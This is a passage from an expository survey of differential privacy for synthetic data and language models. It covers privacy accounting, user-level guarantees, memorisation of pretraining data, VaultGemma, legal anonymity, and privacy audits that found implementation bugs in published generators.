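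A hospital can still filter by rules that do not use the patient records. It can delete synthetic records of pregnant men, or remove unique rows from the synthetic table, as the Israeli team did.

### Monthly releases

Drawing more records from the same generator never adds to the privacy loss, but the generator gradually goes out of date. Suppose the hospital retrains it every month on all the records so far, each time with μ = 0.5. After 12 months, the total for a patient who was in the data from the start is

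μ = √(12 × 0.5²) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, one release has an ε of about 2.0, and all 12 together have an ε of about 8.4. Keeping the year's total at μ = 0.5 would limit each release to a μ of 0.14, which takes about 3.5 times as much noise. Starting each month's training from the previous model may save computing time, but it does not reduce the privacy loss from reading the old records again.

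The total stays at 0.5 if each month's generator learns only from that month's new records, because each record is then used once. But each generator has far fewer patients to learn from, and a patient admitted in several months contributes several records.

Most research on private synthetic data assumes a single release, as *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* (2024) notes. When new data keep arriving, methods for continual release give one privacy guarantee that covers the whole series of outputs. Many of these methods build on a technique for keeping a running count.

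Suppose the hospital publishes a running total of its flu patients every day for 1,000 days. Recounting everyone each day would use the first patient's record 1,000 times. Instead, the program adds noise once to the count for each day, each pair of days, each block of four days, and so on up to 512. A flu diagnosis then affects at most ten noisy counts. The total for the first seven days is the sum of the noisy counts for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. No total needs more than nine counts, so the noise in each total also stays moderate.

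Repeating a method designed for a single release either breaks the privacy guarantee or makes the data much less useful, according to *An Algorithm for Streaming Differentially Private Data* (2024). Its algorithm keeps private running counts for the regions of a map and draws synthetic locations from them. The algorithm in *Online Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Vershynin and Zhu, 2024) produces a new synthetic dataset at every time step, with no limit on the number of steps, for records made up of numbers between 0 and 1.

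These methods rely on noisy counts, so they do not directly help a hospital whose generator is a neural network. If the hospital retrains the generator with DP-SGD, it has to add up the privacy losses and decide in advance how many updates it can make within its privacy budget.

### Adding up the whole pipeline

For a single release, counting every step need not raise the total very much. Suppose the hospital's pipeline has these four parts:

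| Use of the patient records | μ |
|---|---|
| Finding ranges, categories and bins | 0.10 |
| Choosing the learning rate | 0.15 |
| Training with DP-SGD | 0.30 |
| Counting patients with each diagnosis | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.36 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, training alone has an ε of about 1.13, and the full pipeline has an ε of about 1.40. The smaller parts add little because the total depends on the squares of the parts.

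The total privacy loss of a real pipeline is harder to calculate because its parts use different kinds of noise. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, but private methods for choosing something, such as the most useful column to measure next, often use the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random and gives better options a higher probability. Researchers normally converted each part's guarantee into a common form, such as Rényi DP, which lost some precision.

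In October 2026, Ganev and colleagues published two ways to describe the exponential mechanism more accurately. The first is a privacy loss distribution, which software can combine directly with the one for DP-SGD. The second is a bound in Gaussian DP. If the mechanism's privacy loss always lies within an interval of length ν, then

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1 / (e^(ν/2) + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For ν = 1, this gives μ = 0.62.

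They use the second result for AIM, the count-based generator that produces the attributes in Hu and colleagues' text method. AIM alternates between choosing a set of columns with the exponential mechanism and measuring it with Gaussian noise. The first result generally does not work inside AIM, because AIM sets its budget as it runs. For a choice with ν = 1, the new bound gives μ = 0.62, which is higher than the 0.5 from an older analysis. The total is still lower with the new bound, because AIM uses most of its budget on the measurements, which Gaussian DP describes exactly.

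The hospital also has to decide how much noise each part should add. There is no simple way to divide a target ε between the parts, because their epsilons do not add up exactly. Ganev and colleagues solve this with a search procedure called MixCal:

1. Convert the target ε and δ into a provisional budget in a form that adds up simply.
2. Divide it by chosen weights, such as 10% for preprocessing and 90% for AIM, and set the noise for each part.
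3. Compute the real total ε with privacy loss distributions.
4. If the total is below the target, increase the provisional budget, and if it is above, reduce it. Repeat until the two match.

The provisional budget only guides the search, so its imprecision does not make the final guarantee worse.

On four standard tables with known categories, the new version of AIM reduced errors in the synthetic data's column statistics by only 3% on average at the same ε. With private preprocessing included, the reduction was just over 2%. For pipelines that combine AIM with DP-SGD, the table shows the noise multiplier that DP-SGD needs for a given total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶.

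| Accounting and sampling | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi DP, Poisson subsampling | 2.34 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| PLD, Poisson subsampling | 2.18 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| PLD, random allocation | 2.25 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

PLD accounting allows 4% to 7% less noise with Poisson subsampling. It also makes random allocation possible, which needs the least noise of the three at every ε in the table except ε = 1.

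Tighter privacy accounting can lower ε much more when preprocessing uses only a sample of the records. Ganev and colleagues calculated the privacy loss of binning 16 numerical columns, which takes 64 uses of the exponential mechanism. Their accounting gave an ε 5.6% lower than Rényi DP when binning used all the records, and 66.7% lower when it used a random sample of one record in 64.

They have not found the best way to divide the budget, so a publisher still has to choose the weights. Numerical data also remain difficult. Compared with the tests on tables whose categories were already known, errors fell for mostly categorical datasets but rose for mostly numerical ones.

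## Whose data does the guarantee cover, and against what?

An ε applies to one privacy unit, even when it counts every use of the data, and that unit is often smaller than a person. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that most evaluations of private language models treat each text as the unit. Anyone who contributed several texts then has a weaker guarantee than the published ε.

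### A person who wrote ten of the texts

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a language model on messages from its patients, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each message. Alice wrote ten of them. To compare the training data with and without her, we have to remove all ten messages, one after another. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, plus δ. After ten removals the factor is e¹⁰, so Alice's ε is 10. The δ terms also add up, and each further removal multiplies the earlier ones by e. For a person with k records, this argument, known as group privacy, gives a guarantee of

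kε and δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

For Alice, δ grows by a factor of about 12,800, to 0.13. To keep her δ at 10⁻⁵, the hospital would need a δ of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each message. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of dividing the target ε and δ by the largest number of records per person. The rule works for ε but is too lenient for δ. In this example it would divide δ by 10, while the general theorem requires dividing it by about 12,800.

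The theorem has to hold for every private algorithm, so its bound is looser than necessary for DP-SGD. In Gaussian DP, a group of ten has ten times the μ. An ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, so Alice's μ is about 2.7. At ε = 10, her δ is then about 0.004 instead of the theorem's 0.13. At δ = 10⁻⁵, her ε is about 14.

These figures rely on the Gaussian approximation, but *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) describes a way to compute a proper bound. If each message has a 1% chance of entering a batch, about 90% of batches contain none of Alice's messages, 9% contain one and 0.4% contain more. An accountant can compute the privacy loss distribution for this mixture and combine it over all the steps. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, report that earlier calculations overestimated the noise needed by orders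 of magnitude. In those calculations ε grew exponentially with the number of texts per person, but in the new analysis it grows almost linearly.

### Training with the person as the unit

Under user-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one person contributed. The hospital can achieve this by capping the number of messages per patient and running ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise for a group of that size. Alternatively, it can change DP-SGD itself. In the version that Chua and colleagues tested, each step goes as follows:

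1. Draw a random batch of people instead of texts.
2. For each person, pick several texts and average their gradients.
3. Clip each person's average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise and update the model.

Alice can now shift the sum by at most C, whether she wrote one message or a thousand. The accountant works as before, but uses the number of people instead of the number of texts.

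The main drawback of protecting each person rather than each text is that a dataset has fewer people than texts. Chua and colleagues used 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron, written by about 18,000 senders, an average of 13.2 emails each. A batch of 600 emails would include any given email with a probability of 0.25%, while a batch of 600 senders would include any given sender with a probability of 3.3%. By the scaling rule for DP-SGD, the same ε therefore requires about 13 times as much noise. The model also learns less from prolific writers. Half the senders had at most two emails and one had 5,049, but the limit on a sender's influence on each step is the same for all of them.

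They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With at most ten emails per sender, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. A cap of five was better at ε = 1, because the benefit of less noise outweighed the loss of data. Sampling people instead of emails gave 34.0 at ε = 1 and 29.9 at ε = 8, so neither method was better at both values of ε.

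On larger models, Ganesh and Charles found that sampling people usually worked better. Both methods also outperformed the pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned. For the method that samples texts, they recommend setting the cap at the median number of texts per person. This avoids trial runs, but the median comes from the private data, so the hospital would have to estimate it privately.

User-level DP also depends on knowing who each person is. Ponomareva and colleagues note that if the unit is one account and Alice has two, her ε might rise from 1 to 2. For data that may belong to several people, such as an email thread, they describe a selection procedure in which each person proposes texts up to a personal limit, and a text enters the training set only if everyone linked to it proposes it.

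A group of hospitals might want each hospital to be one unit, so that the data reveal little about any single hospital. This is rarely practical with DP-SGD, because privately fine-tuning a language model typically requires at least tens of thousands of units.

### Duplicates and facts about relatives

Suppose a doctor copies a paragraph about Alice into five later notes. If the privacy unit is one note, the paragraph gets only the weaker guarantee for a group of six notes. If the unit is one patient and all six notes are in Alice's file, the ordinary ε covers them all.

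Facts about a person are harder to protect when they appear in other people's files. Alice's brother may have told his doctor that she carries a gene for a serious disease. Removing Alice's file leaves that fact in the training data, so her guarantee does not cover it. Her brother's guarantee limits the influence of his file, and this still hides the fact if it appears nowhere else. But if the fact appears in Alice's file and those of four relatives, an attacker could learn it from the combined influence of all five files. The group privacy guarantee for those files has an ε five times as large.

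The publisher usually cannot count such links because no database records every person a text describes. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend removing names and other identifiers before training, in addition to using DP. Replacing a name with a random one keeps the text realistic, but an unusual medical history can still identify someone.

In practice, a private model may fail to learn a fact even when several records contain it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles, with each 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. They found that a private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and that under stricter budgets it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. This suggests a lower risk of direct disclosure, but an attacker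 may still detect the influence of a record whose facts the model cannot state.

The models also made false statements instead of leaving information out. On articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of the claims in the non-private model's text were correct, compared with 31.6% for the model trained at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. Anyone who uses synthetic clinical notes to study treatments should therefore not rely on the medical claims in them.

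### The data used for pretraining

When the hospital fine-tunes a public model with DP-SGD, the ε guarantee covers only the hospital's texts. The model may still reproduce anything it memorised from its pretraining data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* to calling such a model "privacy-preserving". They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chats with ε = 0.1. A customer, Peter W., types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company could truthfully reply that the number came from the web, not from its chats.

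The company is imaginary, but Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 has memorized his number. He had put it in a document for another purpose and had not agreed to this use. Other people never chose to publish their data. For example, GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably did not know anyone had recorded it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm by leaking personal information even if the information was already online, because the model can spread it far beyond the place where someone posted it. They compare this to doxxing, where someone gathers scattered personal details and publishes them in one place. They also fear that people who see such leaks will lose trust in DP even where it covers all the data, as in a census. Pretraining only on carefully chosen texts, or on texts whose owners have consented,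 would reduce the problem, but much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from huge collections that nobody has checked.

When a hospital publishes synthetic notes, a real phone number in them may belong to someone who was never a patient. The privacy guarantee still holds for the patients, but it does not cover the phone number's owner.

### Does public data help when the private data are unusual?

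Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the large gains reported from pretraining would carry over to sensitive data. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a classifier trained privately from scratch reached 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 87% at ε = 1. But the public and private images in such tests are very similar, and ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10. CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using that dataset's training images, which amounts to ε = 0.

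Medical images may be different. Tramèr and colleagues cite another web-trained model that scored 59.6% on a medical test where guessing gives 50%. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that pretraining helps most when the public data resemble the private data, but that a closer resemblance makes it harder to argue that the public data are not sensitive.

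Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* with experiments on one dataset of lymph-node tissue images and two of satellite images, all very different from ordinary web images. CLIP alone did no better than guessing on the tissue images. Keeping CLIP's image features fixed and training only a simple final layer with DP-SGD beat private training from scratch on all three datasets, by up to 67%.

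The proposed explanation is that a model can learn from public data which features matter, even if it cannot learn the private task itself that way. If a few combinations of features are enough for both the public and private tasks, private training has far fewer parameters to learn, so it needs fewer records.

This is good evidence that public features can help with unfamiliar images, but the size of the gain is less certain. On the tissue images, the only medical set of the three, the improvement was at most 4%. All the models used batches of 32, which is very small for DP-SGD and probably hurt training from scratch most. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple network that the error after private fine-tuning grows with the difference between the public and private features. If the difference is large enough, pretraining can be worse than training from scratch.

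Tramèr and colleagues have since acknowledged a study in which pretrained models came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays. The study did not include private training from scratch, so it cannot show how much pretraining helped. For text, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports that general pretraining still seems to work well on unfamiliar private data. These results concern accuracy, not the privacy of people whose data is on the web, so they do not answer the objection about Peter W.

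### Pretraining with differential privacy

A more direct answer is to use DP-SGD for pretraining too. Google did this with VaultGemma, which at its release in September 2025 was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

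The guarantee covers a single training sequence rather than a person or a document. The training program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it did so fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so by the general group privacy theorem, a short document in seven sequences has an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If all 13 trillion tokens in the dataset went into training, there were about 12.7 billion sequences. The δ for one sequence would then be slightly above 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, which is less strict than the usual practice of setting δ below 1/n.

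In the blog post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn facts that occur in many. They say that user-level DP would be better where the data map clearly to users. Web text rarely does, because one person's details can appear on pages written by many others.

The VaultGemma Team tested for memorisation by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, exactly or approximately, while the non-private Gemma models all did so at a detectable rate. The guarantee does not cover VaultGemma's tokenizer, which is the same non-private one that other Gemma models use.

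Privacy made the model much less capable. The table gives its scores on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Private? | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | No | 6% | 48% |

If a hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma with DP-SGD, both its patients and the people in the web data would have a formal guarantee. For someone in both datasets, the privacy losses from the two training runs would combine. But the hospital would start from a much weaker model than the public alternatives.

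### How much protection does an epsilon of 8 or 10 give?

Many publishers and researchers use values of ε much larger than VaultGemma's 2. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that many real deployments use ε between 1 and 20. Tramèr and colleagues call ε = 8 "fairly weak", and the belief limits support that description because they allow an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.97% at that value.

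Ponomareva and colleagues count values of ε up to 10 as reasonable, although they also describe ε = 10 as "formally almost vacuous". They defend such values on practical grounds, because large generators currently lose too much quality at a small ε and the formal analysis assumes an attacker far stronger than most real ones. They therefore encourage publishers who use values between 1 and 10 to run privacy audits and to remove identifiers from the training data.

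This defence gives up part of what makes DP attractive. A small ε limits every attack, including those not yet invented. An audit can test only known attacks, so a publisher who relies on one is no longer relying mainly on the theorem. Epsilon is also an imperfect guide to practical leakage. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research showing that training runs with the same ε and δ can leak very different amounts, depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

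Still, an ε of 10 is better than no limit, and the full privacy curve of a DP-SGD run may show much stronger protection than ε alone. The privacy unit matters at least as much as ε. Ponomareva and colleagues' ranges apply when the unit is a person or each person contributes only one record. An ε of 8 per message falls outside their reasonable range for a patient who wrote ten messages.

### Is the synthetic data anonymous in law?

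EU and UK data protection law applies to the training, whatever the ε, because the hospital processes real patients' records. The law does not apply to anonymous information, but it is an open question whether the resulting model and synthetic table are anonymous.

Ganev and De Cristofaro set out the position of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as of January 2026. The ICO requires the risk of identifying someone to be "sufficiently remote", but not zero. It considers the methods that people are reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. The test is whether a competent and motivated intruder could identify anyone. The assessment covers three risks:

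- **Singling out:** isolating one person from the others.
- **Linkability:** combining datasets in a way that identifies a person.
- **Inference:** deducing something about a person from other attributes.

The ICO suggests using DP with synthetic data to protect outliers and other vulnerable people. But regulators and researchers have not agreed on an ε that makes data anonymous, so a DP guarantee alone does not determine whether the data is legally anonymous.

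Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that publishers should assess the model, not just one table drawn from it, because many current products let customers query the model. They note that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has also recommended considering direct access when judging whether an AI model is anonymous. If a hospital publishes one table and deletes the model, this approach may be stricter than the law requires, since nobody can attack the deleted model. If the model was trained with DP, the same ε covers both the model and the table.

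They test each legal risk with a corresponding attack, such as membership inference for linkability. They conclude that DP can reduce all three risks enough for models and synthetic data to count as anonymous, if the publisher applies it properly and in a suitable context. In their view, synthetic data without DP does not meet this standard, even if it passes similarity tests.

The argument is weakest for inference. Taken literally, the inference risk could include predicting Alice's illness from patterns that hold for patients in general, which DP does not prevent. Ganev and De Cristofaro count only what someone can learn because Alice's record was in the data. This reading is sensible, but a regulator or court need not adopt it.

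The law protects people, so a hospital that reports ε per message has not shown how well it protects a patient who wrote fifty messages. If the hospital releases a fine-tuned model that can complete Peter W.'s phone number, which the model learned in pretraining, the model still discloses personal data, however small the ε for the hospital's patients.

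## What do attacks on the released data find?

A privacy proof puts an upper limit on what an attacker can learn. In a privacy audit, the auditor finds a lower limit by attacking the generator many times and converting the success rate into the smallest ε consistent with it.

The auditor picks a dataset D and a target record, such as Alice's. In each round, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to train the generator on D or on D plus the target. The attacker knows D, the target and the training algorithm, receives a synthetic table, and guesses whether the target was in the training data. After enough rounds, the auditor can estimate the true-positive rate (TPR), how often the attacker says "yes" when the target was there, and the false-positive rate (FPR), how often the attacker says "yes" when it was not.

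Under DP, the TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, plus δ. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the attacker has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 5%. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the ratio of TPR to FPR is 8, so ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. If the hospital promised ε = 1, there is an error in its code or its proof. If it promised ε = 4, the result is consistent with the promise but does not confirm it, because the true ε could still be above 4.

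Sampling error lowers the bound. With 1,000 rounds of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be 37% and 6.5%, which reduces the bound to about 1.7. Sampling error also caps the bound, however badly the generator leaks. An attacker who makes no mistakes in 2,000 rounds might still have an error rate of 0.4%, so the bound from an audit of this size can't exceed about 5.6.

Auditors can often prove more if they know that the algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP. The bound is then μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR), which gives μ ≥ 1.39 for the same attacker. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that corresponds to an ε of about 6.4 instead of 2.1. The difference comes from extrapolating the Gaussian curve to error rates far smaller than any the auditor observed. Modi and colleagues warn that this extrapolation can inflate the measured ε when the algorithm's real curve has another shape.

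### Six generators under attack

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind on tables, an audit of two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. PrivBayes adds noise to tables that describe how each column depends on a few others. MST adds Gaussian noise to counts for single columns and selected pairs of columns. DPWGAN is the closest of the three to a generator trained with DP-SGD, because it is a GAN whose discriminator learns from clipped and noisy gradients. One implementation each of MST and DPWGAN came from a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where experts had checked the code.

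Each experiment used 10,000 trained generators: 6,000 to train the attack if it needed training, 2,000 to set its decision threshold, and 2,000 to measure the result. Each experiment took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on one server and was feasible only because the models were small.

The first tests used ordinary data: 1,000 records from a census dataset or a log of fire-service calls. The target was the most exposed of 100 unusual records. The attacker had only the synthetic table and counted how many rows matched combinations of the target's values. Four of the six implementations leaked more than their stated ε allowed, at both ε = 1 and ε = 4, because they read the lists of categories directly from the private data. For the two competition entries, the measured ε was about 0.

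Annamalai and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, which guesses "yes" if some synthetic record is very close to the target. It detected only 7 of the 16 violations that the counting attack found. In the other nine cases, its AUC was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, while the counting attack's was at least 0.95. Distance to the nearest record mainly reveals copying of whole records, and these generators leaked information in other ways.

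The remaining tests used worst-case datasets. Apart from the target, most had only two records, and some had three columns. In some tests, D contained a copy of the target, and the attacker had to tell one copy from two. Both datasets therefore had the same categories, which ruled out the leak already found. Real training sets are much larger, but the guarantee has to hold for tiny ones too, and one record has far more influence in them.

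The table shows the measured ε when the promised ε was 4. Where Annamalai and colleagues give two slightly different figures, it shows both.

| Implementation | Attacker has samples | Attacker has the model | Attacker also controls gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.4 | 4.6 | – |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.6 | 3.2–3.4 | – |
| MST (NIST) | 0 | 2.1 | – |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0 | 3.1–3.2 | – |
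| DPWGAN (NIST) | 0 | Well below 4 | 2.9–3.0 |

In the last column, the attacker replaces the target's gradient at every step with a vector with a single non-zero entry, then looks for that entry in the model's updates. Nobody outside the hospital could do this, but the proof for DP-SGD covers this attack. For promised values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the measured values for DPWGAN were 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31.

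For MST at least, the zeros in the first column are probably due in part to a weak audit, so they may overstate how much publishing only samples protects people. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) ran new audits at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, where earlier audits had reported zero. The accounting in both algorithms implies μ = 0.45 at that setting. Even a perfect attacker would guess correctly only 59% of the time, so an auditor has to detect a small advantage.

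The auditors trained 5,000 models on ten identical records and 5,000 more with one different record added. The attacker received 50 synthetic records and the noisy counts inside the model. The measured μ was about 0.43, almost the full 0.45. The result depended heavily on how the auditors chose the attacker's cut-off. Choosing the cut-off with the highest estimated leakage on the validation data can select an extreme value that looked good by chance, and the bound then falls to zero on new data. Choosing the cut-off with the largest gap between TPR and FPR was much more stable.

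This result confirms that the noise works as proved, but only for a reduced version of the two algorithms. The main audit used only single-column counts, which makes MST and AIM identical and leaves out the step that selects combinations of columns. The bound is also Bayesian, and the true error rate of such bounds does not always match the stated one. The attacker also saw the noisy counts, so 0.43 does not measure what a synthetic table alone reveals.

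### Errors in published generators

If an audit measures clearly more than the promised ε, the code or the proof almost certainly contains an error. Annamalai and colleagues found several such errors besides the unprotected categories. Synthcity's version of DPWGAN reused a random seed, so its noise was the same in every run and hid nothing. An old version of DataSynthesizer added too little noise, which made the real ε about twice the promised one. The audit measured 2.03 and 3.92 for promised values of 1 and 2. It could not detect the same error at a promised ε of 10, because 2,000 test rounds were too few to prove such a large value.

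The most surprising error was in the DPWGAN code, which the competition's experts had approved. For ε below 0.7, the program used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training. With a batch size of 1, adding one record changed the number of training steps enough to show in the output. When the promised ε was 0.1, the attack on samples measured an ε of 35.8. The attacks on the model had more access but missed the problem because they examined only the discriminator, while the error mostly affected the generator.

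PATE-GAN has an even worse record. It does not add noise to gradients. It divides the private records among several discriminators called teachers, which vote on whether a synthetic record looks real. Noise is added to the votes, a "student" discriminator learns from the noisy result, and the generator learns from the student. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public implementations, three of them by members of the team that invented the method. All six leaked more than the promised ε of 1, even on an ordinary medical dataset and with an attacker who saw only synthetic tables. The code contained 19 privacy violations:

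| Violation | Implementations affected |
|---|---|
| Private records not properly divided among teachers | 4 |
| Column ranges taken directly from the data | 4 |
| Mistakes in the privacy accountant | 3 |
| Wrong noise on the votes | 3 |
| No teachers or votes at all | 2 |
| Wrong scaling of δ | 2 |
| Exact label counts taken from the data | 1 |

Some of these are ordinary mistakes. One program used ^ for powers, but in Python ^ is bitwise XOR, so 10^5 gives 15 instead of 100,000. Another confused a noise parameter λ with 1/λ. This makes no difference at the default λ = 1, but at the λ = 0.001 used in the audit, the noise is a million times too small.

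The label counts also affected accuracy. On a credit-card dataset in which only 0.17% of records are positive, classifiers trained on the original program's synthetic data had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. When Ganev and colleagues gave the program the exact label counts, as its code expects, the AUC rose to 0.88, close to the published figure. So at least some of the published performance seems to have depended on private information that ε did not account for.

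The leak in SmartNoise's version is harder to explain. Its only listed violation makes the accountant overstate ε, which should make the program safer. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the leak may come from differences between PATE-GAN and PATE, the older method that PATE-GAN's privacy analysis is based on. If so, fixing the code would not be enough to stop the leak.

The team reported the problems in June 2024, and by February 2025 the developers had fixed none of them. Two of the affected libraries, SmartNoise and Synthcity, each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

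### Canaries in synthetic text

Training 10,000 large language models for an audit is too expensive, so auditors run many tests on a single model. They write thousands of artificial texts, called canaries, add a random half of them to the training data and keep the other half out. The attacker then guesses, for each canary, whether it was in the training data.

The best choice of canary depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with access to the model can compute the probability it assigns to any text. Strange canaries work well for this attacker because they produce large gradients and no other training text makes them more probable. But a model prompted for an ordinary email rarely generates strange text, so such a canary may leave little trace in the output. Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries for audits of synthetic text in 2025. Each begins like a real record and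 continues with a moderately unusual passage.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues created canaries another way. They asked a language model for plausible emails from an energy company and sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At a temperature of 1 the results read like normal emails, and at 3 they are mostly gibberish. The canaries use no private data, so the auditor can read them freely and insert them several times.

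Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B without DP on the Enron emails, adding ten copies of each of 3,000 canaries. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails with the tuned model. They attacked these emails by fine-tuning a fresh copy of Gemma on them and checking which canaries had become more probable. This attack can detect faint traces spread over the whole collection. The older attack by Meeus and colleagues, in the simplified form tested here, only counts pairs of adjacent tokens.

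| Canary | μ from token pairs | μ from second model | TPR of second model at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opening, unusual ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17% |
| Generated at temperature 1 | 0.23 | 2.23 | 18% |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Held-out Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2% |

The canaries with a real opening did best in the attack they were designed for, but not in the stronger one. Random tokens did worst with the second model, which would be expected if the generator seldom passes on text so unlike its usual output. However, canaries generated at a temperature of 3, which look almost as random, still reached 2.52, so how strange a canary looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how well it works.

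Attackers with the model's weights did much better than those without them and could identify the strongest canaries perfectly. In this experiment, keeping the model secret gave real but far from complete protection.

With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the highest μ from the synthetic emails was only 0.70. In Gaussian DP, μ grows in proportion to the number of copies, so both results correspond to about 0.25 per copy. A DP-SGD run with μ = 0.25 for each text (ε of about 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵) would therefore allow the same attack success against a text repeated ten times. The model trained without DP has no such limit, so another text or a better attack could reveal more.

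Mitchell and colleagues tested DP-SGD by attacking the weights of a smaller model, trained with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. They did not audit synthetic text from a private model. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 if each canary entered five batches, and neither value gives meaningful protection. The noise still clearly reduced the attack's success when training stopped early, but some generated canaries remained detectable. The test shows that good canaries can expose a badly chosen noise level, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much a model with ε = 1 or ε = 8 would leak.

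Another June 2026 paper, *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues), did test synthetic text from DP-SGD, using a method that needs no canaries. The auditor randomly splits the real records in half, uses only one half for training, and then searches the synthetic text for rare details, such as a phone number that belongs to one person. Some matches will be coincidences, which Amin and colleagues call phantom disclosures, and these should be equally common for both halves. An excess of matches from the training half is evidence of a leak.

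For a model fine-tuned without DP, a search for personal details from a finance dataset found 763 matches. The training half accounted for 492, but the other 271 came from people whose records the model had never seen, so counting every match as a leak would greatly exaggerate the problem. The ratio of training matches to unseen matches, 1.8, implies an ε of at least 0.6, or about 0.4 after allowing for sampling error. Searching for copied passages of 11 to 20 words gave minimum ε values of 3.24, 1.16 and 0.34 on the three datasets tested.

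When they trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10, the finance dataset had 26 matches with personal details (15 from the training half and 11 from the other), down from 763. All their lower bounds for DP-SGD were zero. They take this as confirmation that DP works, and the drop in matches is encouraging. But on one of the three datasets, the private model's text contained no matches, so the matching tests had nothing to count. On that dataset, the canary attack by Meeus and colleagues had a statistically significant AUC of 0.56, the same as without DP. This is well within what ε = 10 allows, but it means that some information about the training data had reached the text, even though the new tests gave a lower bound of zero.

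### Weak attacks or loose theory?

Attacks on released samples usually detect far less leakage than the promised ε allows. The attacks may be too weak to find leakage that is there, or the theoretical bound may be loose, at least for an attacker who sees only the samples. Publishing only samples may amplify privacy, but nobody has yet proved this for neural networks.

Results from Mitchell and colleagues directly support the first explanation. With canaries generated at a temperature of 2, the measured μ rose from 0.16 to 2.50 when they changed only the attack and kept the same synthetic emails. An auditor who had used only the first attack would have concluded that the emails revealed almost nothing.

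The theoretical bound is not very loose for the strongest attackers, since the measured privacy loss for DPWGAN was 8.31 against a guaranteed limit of 10. Whether it is looser for an attacker who has only the released table is unknown. A low measured loss in that case could mean either that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak, so settling the question would take a tighter proof or a stronger attack.

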